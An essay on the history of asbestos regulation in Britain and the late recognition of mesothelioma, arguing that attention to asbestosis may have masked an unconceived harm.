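# Asbestos and mesothelioma as a case of known harms masking unconceived ones

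## Asbestos, its diseases and the idea of an unconceived harm

Asbestos is the commercial name for a group of fibrous, heat-resistant minerals whose dust causes lung scarring and several cancers when inhaled. Britain introduced its first regulations on asbestos dust in 1931, after a government inquiry into the scarring, known as asbestosis. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to a different disease, mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months of exposure could cause it, and the tumour appeared on average about forty years later. In *Asbestos*, their chapter of a 2001 European Environment Agency report, Gee and Greenberg describe many of the South African cases as environmental, including those of people who had played on mine waste as children. The British rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so even full compliance would not have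 protected people exposed this way.

By 1960, British factory inspectors, chest physicians and manufacturers had been dealing with asbestos as a dangerous dust for thirty years. Their experience with the first disease may have made a second one harder to notice, although one would expect it to have made them the best placed to do so. They already had a name for the danger, a way of measuring it and rules against it, and these could have obscured a different danger. This process can be called masking.

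### The mineral and how it enters the body

Mineralogists sort asbestos into two families, serpentine and amphibole. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a serpentine mineral with curly, flexible fibres. The amphiboles have straighter, stiffer fibres, and two of them, crocidolite (blue asbestos) and amosite (brown asbestos), became important in trade. The World Health Organization's *Elimination of asbestos-related diseases* attributes the commercial value of asbestos to its great tensile strength, poor heat conduction and resistance to chemical attack.

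Chrysotile mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred asbestos products. *Asbestos Neglect*, by Douglas and Van den Borre, lists brake linings, pipe insulation, roofing and cement, as well as toasters, piano felts, cigarette filters and artificial snow. People also expected asbestos to save lives. One writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos insulation could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. As late as 1967 the *Lancet*, a British medical journal, argued that asbestos would save more lives than it put at risk. That judgement rested on what Gee and Greenberg call a gross underestimate of the harm.

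A visible strand of asbestos is a bundle of about two million much finer fibrils, and sawing, wear or crumbling releases them. How far a fibre travels into the lung depends mainly on its thickness. One thinner than about three microns (thousandths of a millimetre) can reach the air sacs even if it is many times longer than that. Scavenger cells in the lung engulf and remove short fibres but cannot enclose long ones, which stay and keep the tissue inflamed. Some fibres also reach the pleura, the thin membrane that lines the chest and covers the lungs. They may pass through the lung tissue or travel in the lymph, but physiologists have not settled which route matters more.

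### Three diseases

Asbestosis is chronic and irreversible. According to *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026), the annual review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, only heavy exposure produces clinically significant asbestosis within a person's lifetime. The disease can therefore be controlled by limiting exposure to dust, since less dust means less scarring, and below some level the scarring progresses too slowly to make anyone ill in their lifetime.

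Lung cancer is harder to attribute to asbestos, because a tumour caused by asbestos usually looks like any other. HSE therefore estimates the number of such deaths from population studies instead of counting them. Smoking makes attribution harder still. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1979 study in which asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about 5 times, smoking alone about 10 times, and the two together more than 50 times. Adding the separate effects would give about 15.

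Mesothelioma is so rare in people who have not breathed asbestos that the UK Health and Safety Executive treats the annual number of deaths as a gauge of past exposure. The disease can follow exposure that no one at the time would have considered work with asbestos. In May 2000 the family of a British surgeon won £1.15 million in compensation for his death from mesothelioma at 47. As a student and trainee he had used the tunnels under Middlesex Hospital in London, where damaged pipe insulation shed crocidolite asbestos dust.

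| | Asbestosis | Asbestos-related lung cancer | Mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure typically needed | Heavy, usually for ten years or more | Usually ten years or more; smoking multiplies the risk | Sometimes only months; household and neighbourhood exposure can suffice |
| Latency (first exposure to disease) | From ten years or so in the dustiest early factories to several decades | About 20–25 years | Typically at least 30 years; about 40 on average |
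| Outcome | Irreversible, often worsens, sometimes fatal | Usually fatal within a few years of diagnosis | Almost always fatal, often within a year of the first symptoms |
| Deaths in Great Britain, 2024 | 503 death certificates mention it (without mesothelioma) | Roughly 2,000, by estimate | 2,146 |

The type of fibre matters much more for mesothelioma than for lung cancer. In a pooled analysis of worker studies cited by HSE, workers who had breathed crocidolite had 341 mesotheliomas and 160 lung cancers beyond the expected number. For amosite the figures were 44 and 137, and for chrysotile 55 and more than 500. A doctor at a factory that spun mostly chrysotile could therefore have seen plenty of asbestosis and lung cancer but very little mesothelioma, and had little reason to suspect that crocidolite was causing it elsewhere. By 1986 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed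 all three types as carcinogens with no known safe level of exposure.

HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives the latest count, a provisional 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024. This is down from 2,255 in 2023 and an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020. That average was about ten times the level of the early 1970s. Most of the people who died breathed the dust when industry used asbestos heavily, between 1950 and 1980, and more than 70 per cent of deaths are now in people over 75. HSE thinks it likely that most of the women who die of mesothelioma never handled asbestos directly at work.

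Worldwide numbers are much less certain, partly because almost no data exist for the countries that now use the most asbestos. Sung, Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Global cancer statistics 2024*, estimate 27,350 new cases and 22,715 deaths in 2024, whereas Douglas and Van den Borre quote an earlier estimate of 38,400 deaths a year. For all asbestos diseases, WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) gives more than 200,000 deaths a year from exposure at work, based on estimates for 2016.

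### Measuring the dust

Since the late 1960s regulators have mostly expressed dust limits in fibres per millilitre of air (f/ml). An inspector draws a known volume of air through a filter and counts the fibres on it under an optical microscope. By convention, the count includes only fibres longer than five microns and at least three times as long as they are wide. One f/ml equals a million fibres per cubic metre. A worker who breathes ten cubic metres during a shift at 2 f/ml, the limit Britain adopted in 1969, takes in about 20 million countable fibres.

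The count leaves out fibres that the optical microscope cannot show, and monitoring the finest fibrils accurately requires an electron microscope. This has affected policy. When HSE recommended a limit for the general public in the late 1980s, it chose 0.1 f/ml, the lowest concentration the optical method could detect. That detection limit does not show whether 0.1 f/ml is safe.

The usual unit for exposure over a working life is the fibre-year, which is one fibre per millilitre of air (f/ml) breathed for one working year. Ten years at 2 f/ml and one year at 20 f/ml both come to 20 fibre-years, so the unit treats long, light exposure and short, heavy exposure as equivalent. This assumption is serviceable for asbestosis but more doubtful for a cancer whose risk depends so much on the time since exposure began.

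### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in which the editors of the 2001 report draw conclusions from asbestos and other cases, distinguishes three conditions that can help classify the failure to foresee mesothelioma. Under *risk*, people know all the possible outcomes in advance and can attach adequate probabilities to them. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, some of the outcomes have not occurred to them.

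Asbestos provides examples of risk, uncertainty and ignorance. The chance of asbestosis at a given dust level is a risk once researchers have followed enough workers for long enough. In the 1940s, the suggestion that asbestos caused lung cancer was a case of uncertainty, at least for those who had read the case reports, because they knew the possible outcome but not how likely it was. Mesothelioma in 1931 looks like ignorance. The editors class it as a surprise, along with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, a possibility that had gone unnoticed before 1974.

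Ignorance differs from the other two conditions in that assessors may not notice it. They can list the known outcomes of a hazard, give each a probability and check that the probabilities sum to one, and the calculation will not reveal that an outcome is missing. An *unconceived harm* is a harm missing from the list because the assessors have not thought of it. Whether a harm is unconceived depends on who is assessing the hazard and when. A harm that somebody proposed and the assessors dismissed does not count, since they had thought of it.

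The editors further divide ignorance into two kinds. In *institutional ignorance*, the relevant information exists somewhere in society but has not reached the people who decide, which better communication can fix. In *societal ignorance*, nobody has the information. Here the editors recommend research and a greater diversity of technologies, reasoning that a surprise does less damage when the world does not depend on a single material.

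Institutional ignorance is hard to distinguish from societal ignorance in the asbestos case. Gee and Greenberg note that doctors had observed mesotheliomas in association with asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s. If those observations amounted to knowledge of the hazard, the ignorance of regulators in 1955 was institutional, and they should have read more widely. If the observations were isolated and no one had yet connected them into a hypothesis, the ignorance was still society's. The second reading seems closer to the truth for most of the period, though it is harder to defend as 1960 approaches.

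Philosophers of technology argue that if some effects of a new material can come to light only after many people have lived with it for years, then putting it on the market is an experiment on its users and their neighbours. The European Environment Agency takes this idea from Krohn and Weyer, who argued in 1994 that society is the laboratory in which the full consequences of an innovation become known.

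### The masking claim

A known harm masks an unconceived one when attention to the known harm, or success in managing it, delays recognition of the other. Ignorance alone does not imply masking, since people may fail to think of a harm simply because it is obscure.

The agency's editors come close to saying this in several places. They write that clinicians' preoccupation with immediate, acute effects strongly influenced the standards for asbestos and ionising radiation, while long-term effects remained relatively neglected. This is slightly inaccurate for asbestos, because asbestosis is itself a chronic disease that takes years to develop. The more important contrast is between a disease of heavy exposure and a disease that light exposure can also cause. Their example of sulphur dioxide fits better. Taller chimneys relieved the surrounding towns of smoke, and the editors suggest that this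 success may have inhibited attention to the acid gases travelling much further afield. Their "may" is warranted, since they offer the pattern as an interpretation and do not test it.

The claim also does not imply that Britain was wrong to regulate against asbestosis. The same dust causes both diseases, and Gee and Greenberg argue that earlier and firmer action against asbestosis would also have reduced the later toll of cancer. Dust control could prevent mesothelioma even while the thinking that came with it kept people from recognising the disease.

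Put so generally, the masking claim is too loose to check. It divides into four narrower ones:

1. The authorities fitted their rules to asbestosis, and so left out people and processes for which asbestosis was a small danger and mesothelioma a large one.
2. Doctors, inspectors and companies misread evidence of other diseases by treating it as evidence about asbestosis, whether as a complication of it or as a relic of the dusty conditions that had produced it.
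3. Work on asbestosis drew time, money and curiosity away from the search for other harms.
4. Progress against asbestosis raised confidence in the safety of asbestos as a whole further than the evidence could justify.

Each of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. The claim about rules is the easiest to examine, since one can compare the regulations with the places where cases later appeared. But a narrow rule supports masking only if its drafters used asbestosis to decide what it should cover. They might have kept it narrow to save manufacturers money. The claim about misreading depends on what doctors wrote when they found an unexpected tumour in an asbestos worker.

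It is much harder to establish that asbestosis diverted attention from unknown diseases, because no one can observe the research that people would have done if asbestosis had never existed. Asbestosis might even have helped investigators find unknown diseases, because it brought asbestos workers to chest physicians and, after death, to pathologists. In autopsies of people with asbestosis, British factory inspectors found the high rate of lung cancer that they reported in 1949.

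Latency provides a fairly sharp test of the claim about confidence. Someone who declares a factory safe ten years after it installed better ventilation cannot be relying on observation of a disease that takes forty years to appear. Their confidence must rest on something else, and the question is whether that was asbestosis. But latency is also the simplest alternative to every form of the masking claim. Heavy use of asbestos in Britain came after the Second World War, so even the most open-minded observers would have been slow to notice a cancer with a forty-year delay. The masking claim is needed only if latency, concealment by companies, weak enforcement and the cost of doing without the mineral do not fully explain why recognition came so late.

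## How asbestosis was recognised and regulated, 1898 to 1938

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. She and her superior, Adelaide Anderson, had visited a works where people sifted, mixed and carded (combed) the fibre without ventilation. Thomas Legge, the Factory Department's medical inspector, examined the dust under a microscope, and Deane described its particles as sharp, jagged and glass-like. The government did not regulate the dust until 1931.

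Deane's warning was easy to miss. Asbestos was one of four dusty trades in the 1898 report, and the 536-page report for 1899 gave it fewer than six lines, according to Bartrip's *Too little, too late?* (1998). Greenberg (2008) writes in *Selikoff, asbestos and “la trahison des clercs”* that Deane's colleagues seem never to have cited her or the other women inspectors who raised the subject after her.

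### Isolated warnings

In 1899 Montague Murray, a physician at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in a carding room. He said he was the only survivor of the ten people working there when he started, and that the others had died at about thirty. The man died in 1900, and the post-mortem showed scarring of the lungs without tuberculosis. Regan (1971), in *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis*, adds that the lung tissue contained spicules of asbestos. In 1906 Murray described the case to a government committee on compensation for industrial diseases, though he thought factories had improved since. The committee left asbestos off its list.

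The same year, Denis Auribault, a French factory inspector, reported about fifty deaths among women at a textile works that had switched from cotton to asbestos. He drew up plans to contain the dust and remove it by suction, but the French government did little about them. In 1910 British inspectors learned that phthisis (a wasting disease of the lungs, usually tuberculosis) had killed five people in five years at an asbestos factory with fewer than forty staff. Edgar Collis, a medical inspector, visited it and two others. He recommended less dusty methods, exhaust ventilation and yearly medical examinations.

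Five years later Collis surveyed the industrial dust diseases in a series of public lectures and left asbestos out. Greenberg calls this a mystery but sees no conspiracy in it. Collis was preoccupied with silicosis, the scarring caused by crystalline silica in stone dust, which threatened far more workers. The department investigated asbestos again in 1917, found no further evidence and never published the results.

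Historians disagree about how much to blame the inspectors. Bartrip argues that stringing these remarks together creates an impression of knowledge that nobody had at the time, and that there was no compelling medical evidence before the late 1920s. This is persuasive as an account of what officials knew, but less so as a defence of their failure to investigate. Murray's patient had made a specific claim about nine deaths in one room, and Gee and Greenberg point out that no one checked it or examined the people still working at the factory. A list of names and some death certificates would have helped considerably to test the claim. Legge, who had served on the committee's secretariat, later regretted that he had not examined the workers.

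### From one death to a national inquiry

Nellie Kershaw worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale, Lancashire. In 1922 her doctor, Walter Joss, diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" and said he saw ten to twelve cases of it a year. She died in 1924. The pathologist William Cooke told the inquest that mineral particles from asbestos had scarred her lungs and caused her death. He published the case in the *British Medical Journal* that year and a further paper, "Pulmonary Asbestosis", in 1927.

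Kershaw also had tuberculosis, which left room for doubt about the cause. In February 1928, a Glasgow hospital admitted a patient who had severe scarring but no tuberculosis, and investigators could rule out other infections and industrial dusts. The Factory Department asked Edward Merewether, a medical inspector who had joined the year before, to find out whether the case was isolated or part of a wider problem. Charles Price, an engineering inspector, later added a study of how to suppress the dust.

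Merewether and Price published their findings in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930). Until then, the department had little evidence to work from. A survey in 1910–11 had found no serious hazard, and an experiment on guinea pigs in 1912 had produced only mild scarring. Merewether thought the disease had escaped notice partly because the industry was young and small, and partly because the illness developed slowly, resembled tuberculosis and forced its victims to leave the trade. He also noted that dust research had concentrated on free silica.

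If he was right, asbestosis was itself a masked disease for a time, hidden behind tuberculosis and silicosis. But the evidence for this is suggestive at best. Silicosis deserved more attention on the numbers then available, and asbestosis might have escaped notice anyway because the industry was small and the disease developed slowly.

### What Merewether found

Merewether estimated that 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. He examined 374 of them and excluded 11 whose earlier jobs, in quarries or coal mines for example, might have damaged their lungs. He found definite asbestosis in 95 of the remaining 363, or 26 per cent. Another 21 showed early signs, which he did not count.

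The disease depended heavily on length of service. The last column of the table gives the make-up of the whole workforce in these processes at several factories. Merewether used this to check how typical his sample was.

| Years employed | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Share | All workers at several factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% | 483 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% | 200 |
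| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% | 51 |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% | 24 |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% | 17 |
| Total | 363 | 95 | 26% | 775 |

Later accounts often give different figures. Gee and Greenberg, for instance, put the rate after twenty years at 66 per cent, but the original table has 17 cases among 21 workers, or 81 per cent.

The overall figure of 26 per cent overstates how common asbestosis was in the industry's workforce at the time, because Merewether chose long-serving workers. He corrected for this by applying the rate in each row to the number of workers in the last column. That gives about 94 cases among 775 people, or slightly less than one in eight. Among those with at least five years' service, the proportion was slightly less than one in three.

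Another bias had the opposite effect, lowering the rate he measured, and he could not correct it. With one exception, everyone he examined was at work that day. Suppose 20 of 100 long-serving workers have scarred lungs and half of those 20 have become too ill to work. An examiner visiting the factory would find 10 cases among 90 people, a rate of 11 per cent instead of 20. Merewether and Price wrote that they must have missed advanced cases, and during the inquiry they heard of former asbestos workers with chest complaints who were at home or in sanatoria. To find such cases, they would have had to search sanatorium records, company sickness records and death certificates.

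For asbestosis, this affected only the size of the estimate, because many sick people were still working. But the survey would have missed almost every case of a disease that usually appeared forty years after first exposure. Only 17 of the 775 workers had been in the industry for twenty years or more, and the industry's great expansion had begun less than thirty years before.

Merewether also compared asbestosis rates between jobs. Price's part of the inquiry and some fifty air samples showed that spinning and similar work made relatively little dust, while dry weaving, and opening and shovelling raw fibre, made about twice as much. After ten to fourteen years, 2 of 30 workers in the spinning group had asbestosis, against 22 of 45 in the dustier jobs. Spinning was still unsafe, since by about the fifteenth year the rate among spinners had risen to roughly that of workers in the dustier jobs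 after five years.

He concluded from this that, to stop the disease developing fully within an average working life, factories had to reduce dust to "a figure below that pertaining to spinning" in the years when his patients had been exposed. If they did, he expected asbestosis to fall greatly within about a decade and eventually to disappear almost completely.

### The regulations of 1931

The government moved quickly after the report. The *Workmen's Compensation (Silicosis and Asbestosis) Act 1930* extended the existing compensation law for silicosis to asbestos workers, and the Factory Department began negotiating rules on dust. The law allowed the Home Secretary to impose only rules that were "reasonably practicable", and officials preferred agreement to conflict with employers. They met the asbestos textile firms in July 1930, and a sub-committee of two inspectors and three company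 representatives then worked out the details.

The sub-committee set what it called a "dust datum" to decide which processes required exhaust ventilation. This was the level of dust produced by flyer spinning, a method in which a rotating arm twists the yarn, when done without exhaust in otherwise good conditions. Any process that produced more dust than this needed control.

Merewether had advised keeping dust below the level of spinning, but the sub-committee accepted the level of flyer spinning itself as its datum, a small but important difference. This is defensible because he was referring to past conditions, while the datum assumed good current ones. Still, Kershaw had worked in a spinning room, and some of the spinners Merewether examined were ill. When the Trades Union Congress asked the department to extend the rules to flyer spinning, Duncan Wilson, the deputy chief inspector, refused.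 According to Bartrip, Wilson thought the change unnecessary and certain to provoke the employers. The datum was also a comparison between jobs, not a numerical limit, so an inspector could not check whether a room complied by measuring its air.

The regulations came into force on 1 March 1932. The UK Supreme Court's *McDonald v National Grid Electricity Transmission Plc* (2014) sets out the six groups of factory and workshop processes they covered:

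- breaking, crushing, grinding, mixing and sieving asbestos;
- all stages of making asbestos textiles;
- making insulation slabs and sections;
- making or repairing insulating mattresses;
- dry sawing, grinding and polishing of asbestos goods during their manufacture;
- cleaning the chambers and equipment that collected the dust.

Twelve of the seventeen regulations placed duties on employers and five on workers. Employers had to draw dust away mechanically, provide breathing apparatus for certain tasks and keep young people out of some of the dustiest jobs, unless they already worked in them. Mixing, mattress repair, dry finishing and the cleaning of machinery were exempt if a factory did them only occasionally, employed nobody on them for more than eight hours a week and carried out none of the other listed processes.

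The largest gap was lagging, the insulation that workers plastered or wrapped around boilers and pipes. Merewether and Price had named the insulation of boilers, pipes, engines and ships as the most important use of asbestos outside manufacturing, and noted that contractors did much of it on board ship. In a notice in The Gazette (1931), the Home Secretary certified the "manipulation" of asbestos as dangerous, along with the making of asbestos goods. Yet Wilson left shipboard work out, and when the unions asked for compulsory exhaust ventilation during ship refits, he told them it was impractical.

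For decades it was unclear how far the rules covered lagging on land. In 1949 a senior inspector thought they applied to mixing asbestos in power stations but not to putting insulation on or stripping it off. In 1967 the Factory Inspectorate stated that they did not apply to lagging at all. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that they had always covered mixing asbestos paste for lagging. The case concerned Percy McDonald, who had collected ash from Battersea power station in the 1950s, sometimes wandered into areas where laggers were working, and died of mesothelioma in 2014. *The Shipbuilding and Ship-repairing Regulations 1960* (1960) gave ship workers who sprayed asbestos or broke up old lagging a right to breathing apparatus. The 1931 code stayed in force until *The Asbestos Regulations 1969* (1969) replaced it.

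These gaps bear on the claim that officials fitted the rules to asbestosis and so left out people at risk of mesothelioma. The dust datum fits the claim well, since the sub-committee derived it from the rate of scarring among spinners. The eight-hour exemption fits too, because it makes sense if harm depends on the total amount of dust a person breathes. The omission of ships does not fit, because Wilson thought the rules could not practicably apply to shipboard laggers. Merewether and Price had warned about insulation work, and nothing in Wilson's recorded reasons suggests that he thought these laggers were safe from asbestosis.

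### The American guideline

David Ozonoff notes that Merewether published his medical findings in an American journal at almost the same time. The first widely used numerical limit came from the United States. In 1938 Waldemar Dreessen and colleagues at the US Public Health Service published a study of more than 500 workers in asbestos textile factories in North Carolina. They compared the workers' chest examinations with the dust levels in their jobs. Clear cases of asbestosis occurred only where the air held more than 5 million particles per cubic foot, so they proposed that level as a tentative threshold until someone had better data.

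The inference was reasonable, but it was sound only if enough people had worked below the threshold for long enough for disease to appear. Merewether's spinners had looked fairly healthy for more than ten years before their rate of asbestosis rose, so a survey of them at twelve years would have made the process look safe.

The unit was also a problem. The investigators used an impinger, a device that shoots air into a liquid and traps the dust, and then counted the particles under a microscope. Five million particles per cubic foot is about 177 per millilitre, but this figure is a poor guide to the number of fibres. The count included particles of every shape, from cotton lint to ordinary grit, and the thinnest fibres were invisible at low magnification. Two factories could therefore have the same count and very different amounts of asbestos in the air. The harm could also depend on fibre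 length. In one series of inhalation experiments, short chrysotile fibres at 125 million particles per cubic foot caused no scarring over several years, while long fibres at a third of that concentration caused marked scarring within about two years.

Fibre counts taken with a phase-contrast microscope predict disease better than impinger counts. Haz-Map, a database of occupational diseases, gives such counts for machine operators at one asbestos textile plant. The counts averaged 78 fibres per millilitre between 1930 and 1944 and 24 between 1945 and 1964. Britain's 1969 limit was 2 fibres per millilitre.

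### What the controls achieved, and what they took for granted

Asbestosis did become less common relative to the size of the British industry. Bartrip reports that inspectors recorded 18 deaths in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while the tonnage of asbestos Britain imported for its own use had risen more than sevenfold. On these figures, deaths per tonne fell by over 70 per cent. This overstates the improvement, because those who died in 1957 had breathed the dust of earlier decades, when the industry was smaller. Richard Doll, an epidemiologist who studied asbestos workers in the 1950s, provides better evidence. He found that asbestosis was less common among workers who had spent fewer years in the conditions before 1933. Merewether wrote in 1942 that deaths after very short exposure no longer occurred, though he added that there was a long way to go.

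Early official figures gave limited evidence of how common asbestosis was or whether the new regulations worked. By December 1931 the new medical board had examined 582 workers and found asbestosis in only three, with results pending for 77, according to Hansard (1931). At Merewether's corrected rate, about 70 would have had the disease. The board may have applied a stricter standard because it was deciding who should leave work or receive compensation. In 1934 the Home Secretary told Parliament that his department knew of about 60 deaths from asbestosis and that exposure before the regulations had caused all of them. He was very probably right, since the disease seldom killed within three years, but for the same reason the deaths could not show whether the new conditions were safe.

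The disease also persisted in the United States. Dement, Harris and Symons studied deaths between 1940 and 1975 among 768 white men who had worked with chrysotile textiles, and found 15 deaths from asbestosis or pulmonary fibrosis. This total does not show whether the guideline was too high or employers ignored it. Enforcement was also weak in Britain.

Britain and the United States had both based their controls on the assumption that asbestosis had a threshold. Merewether and Price thought scarring probably required a minimum quantity of dust, although they asked for more research. The British sub-committee and the American investigators used that idea to set a limit on acceptable dust levels. They based the limit only on scarring, so meeting it gave no assurance about any other disease.

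The controls also depended on officials being able to identify the people in danger. Merewether and Price could not say how many people breathed asbestos dust in any amount, and added, "Nor, in fact, would enlightenment on this point be of any particular value." They were trying to isolate the effect of pure asbestos, and because asbestosis is a disease of heavy exposure, it was sensible to start with the 2,200 people who breathed the most dust. Many of the people who later developed mesothelioma belonged to the larger group, which nobody had counted.

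Merewether and Price planned to have workers examined at regular intervals, which they considered the only reliable test of whether the precautions worked. The doctors were to look for fibrosis and tuberculosis in people employed in the industry. Their records would not include a man who developed a tumour twenty years after leaving the factory, or a wife who had washed his overalls.

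## Why mesothelioma was not linked to asbestos until 1960

People in London were dying of mesothelioma before Merewether examined his first asbestos worker. In *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos in the London Area*, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) studied 83 London Hospital patients whose tumours had been confirmed by a pathologist. The earliest died in 1917, and nine more died before 1950. Several of these early patients had asbestos in their lungs or showed asbestosis, but their specimens stayed in the hospital's pathology department until Hourihane, the pathologist, reviewed them in 1964.

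### A tumour whose existence was disputed

In 1843 the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky declared that cancer of the pleura was always secondary, having spread from a tumour elsewhere. *History of mesothelioma* (2011) notes that he later described primary tumours of the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen, which were probably mesotheliomas. But his view of the pleura survived for more than a century. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) traces the later dispute, in which H. E. Robertson denied in 1924 that primary malignant tumours of the pleura existed. R. A. Willis supported him in both editions of a textbook on tumours, in 1948 and 1953, as did Smart and Hinson in 1957.

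The doubters had a reasonable argument, because cancers of the lung, breast and ovary can spread to the linings of the chest and abdomen, and the original tumour may be small enough to be missed in an autopsy. Anyone who believed that pleural cancer was always secondary could explain an apparent exception by supposing that the pathologist had missed the original tumour, so a single autopsy was unlikely to refute that belief.

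Mesothelioma was also hard to identify because its tissue varies. Some mesotheliomas look like carcinomas, which arise from the cells that line organs, some look like sarcomas, which arise from connective tissue, and many contain both patterns. Pathologists in the early twentieth century used some thirty names for tumours of this kind, most often "endothelioma", according to *Epidemiology of Mesothelioma and Historical Background* (Craighead, 2011). Klemperer and Rabin proposed "mesothelioma" in 1931.

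Opinion then shifted slowly. Two American groups, in 1942 and 1950, grew tumour tissue in culture and found evidence that it came from the mesothelium, the layer of cells that covers the pleura. By 1958 pathologists in Sweden, Italy, the United States and Britain had described primary tumours of the pleura. But as late as 1957 the Harvard pathologist Benjamin Castleman reported, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the first mesothelioma he had felt comfortable diagnosing.

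A doctor who accepted Robertson's view had no reason to ask what caused mesothelioma, because on that view each case was a cancer that had spread from another organ. But the view was never universal. McDonald and McDonald (1996), in *The Epidemiology of Mesothelioma in Historical Context*, point out that pathologists had recognised such tumours before anyone mined asbestos commercially. In Leeds, Matthew Stewart taught students about mesothelioma and kept sections of seven human tumours that he considered primary to the pleura. Greenberg and Trott (2007), in *The incidence of intrathoracic tumours in Manchester, 1868-1926*, record that he was also a consultant to large asbestos factories. Disbelief in the tumour therefore cannot explain why he did not connect it with asbestos.

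### Rare, slow and easily mistaken

Few doctors saw enough cases of mesothelioma to notice a pattern. *Rarity of malignant mesothelioma prior to the widespread commercial introduction of asbestos* (2011) reports no cases in 2,025 autopsies at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York between 1883 and 1910. Lieben and Pistawka (1967) cite a later series with four pleural cases in 3,533 autopsies. Craighead recalls that before the 1960s a hospital pathologist might see a case once or twice in a career.

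But a disease's rarity can also help people discover its cause. In *Pott and the prospects for prevention* (1975), Doll reviewed the history of occupational cancers and found that the early discoveries came from clinicians or pathologists who noticed several cases of a rare disease among people in the same line of work. Three cases of a rare cancer in one town can be easier to notice than a doubling in the frequency of a common one. Mesothelioma's rarity delayed its discovery only while the cases were scattered or were mistaken for other diseases.

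Doctors most often mistook mesotheliomas for tuberculosis. A typical patient had shortness of breath, chest pain and fluid around one lung, all of which tuberculosis commonly caused. One woman in the South African series was treated for tuberculous pleurisy for six months before surgeons found her tumour. Craighead thinks doctors also mistook many mesotheliomas in women for breast cancer that had spread to the chest, or ovarian cancer that had spread through the abdomen.

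The delay between exposure and illness hid the cause even from doctors who looked at patients' occupations. In 1927 J. B. Duguid published a study of 10,780 autopsies at the Manchester Royal Infirmary, near some of Britain's oldest asbestos factories. He described five tumours involving the pleura, reported between 1903 and 1922, that did not fit his main groups. He also looked up the occupations of 143 men with chest tumours. The largest groups were 28 "labourers" and nine carters. A man who had left an asbestos mill twenty years earlier would have appeared under his last job. Selikoff, the American physician who studied insulation workers, later suggested re-examining Duguid's cases, but by then the infirmary's specimens were gone. Greenberg and Trott judge from the published descriptions that the five tumours could have been mesotheliomas, but they cannot confirm it.

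Asbestosis may have hidden the tumour more directly. Craighead believes that workers in the dustiest early mills died of asbestosis, or left, before a mesothelioma had time to appear. This is an example of *competing mortality*, in which people die of one disease before another can develop. He gives no figures, but his explanation would fit the Charing Cross patient's account of nine workmates who died at about thirty.

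### What doctors reported before 1960

German pathologists proposed the link first. Riva, Carnevale and colleagues (2010), in *Mesothelioma and asbestos, fifty years of evidence*, credit Hans Wilfrid Wedler in particular, who associated pleural tumours with asbestos in the early 1940s. Few people outside Germany took the idea seriously. The historian Robert Proctor, quoted in the same paper, blames the conservatism of post-war epidemiology and a general disregard for German science after Nazism. Craighead adds that most British and American physicians could not get the wartime papers. Lack of access cannot be the whole explanation, because the *Bulletin of Hygiene*, a British abstracting journal, summarised a 1943 paper by Wedler in 1944. The paper's title mentioned only asbestosis and lung cancer, which may have made the link to pleural tumours easier to overlook.

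Wagner and colleagues found six more cases in the literature:

- Doll's 1955 count of 61 published lung cancers associated with asbestos included one mesothelioma.
- Cartier mentioned two cases from a Canadian chrysotile mine in 1952, as a contribution to the discussion of someone else's paper.
- Van der Schoot described three in a Dutch medical journal in 1958.

Some American epidemiologists knew of the suggested link between asbestos and mesothelioma by the end of the 1950s, but replied that there were too few cases to establish a significant relationship. Their objection was reasonable, since the evidence consisted of six cases from three sources, with no estimate of how many to expect.

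Other cases had probably been published under the wrong diagnosis. In *Carcinoma and Asbestosis of the Lung* (1951), Owen described a ship's steward who died in Bournemouth in 1948 at about 39. He had chest pain and blood-stained fluid around his right lung, and the hospital repeatedly tested the fluid for tuberculosis but found none. Staff looking for cancer cells in material from his airways noticed asbestos bodies, which are fibres that the lung has coated with protein and iron. Nobody had asked about his earlier jobs until then. It turned out that, twenty years earlier, he had spent a year at an asbestos works in east London.

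At the post-mortem, growth at least an inch thick encased the lung and covered the diaphragm. Owen could not tell where it had started. Under the microscope it formed gland-like spaces with small projections, a pattern found in some mesotheliomas. These findings closely resemble mesothelioma, although a description alone cannot confirm it. Owen published the case as a lung cancer and named its three interesting features as the short exposure, the long delay and the unusual tissue. These features later distinguished mesothelioma from the lung cancers of asbestos workers. Owen had asked for Stewart's opinion, and Stewart replied that he was satisfied of a statistical link between asbestosis and cancer, particularly squamous cancer, although this cancer was not squamous.

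The case gives some support to the claim that doctors misread other diseases as part of a familiar one. The familiar disease here was lung cancer in people with asbestosis, a connection physicians had only recently begun to accept. Owen recorded the anomalies honestly and could classify them as cases of that disease.

Whether the link was unconceived therefore depends on whose knowledge is being considered. These reports contain no sign that anyone had thought of it by 1931, so it was probably unconceived for those who drafted the British regulations. Wedler conceived of it in the early 1940s but did not prove it. British officials could have found his work after 1944, and their ignorance was institutional, though a summary of one wartime paper is weak grounds for blaming them. For the American epidemiologists, the link was conceived but unproven. But all these reports concerned people who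 had worked with asbestos. The idea that someone could develop the tumour after merely living near a mine, or with an asbestos worker, seems to have remained unconceived until the late 1950s.

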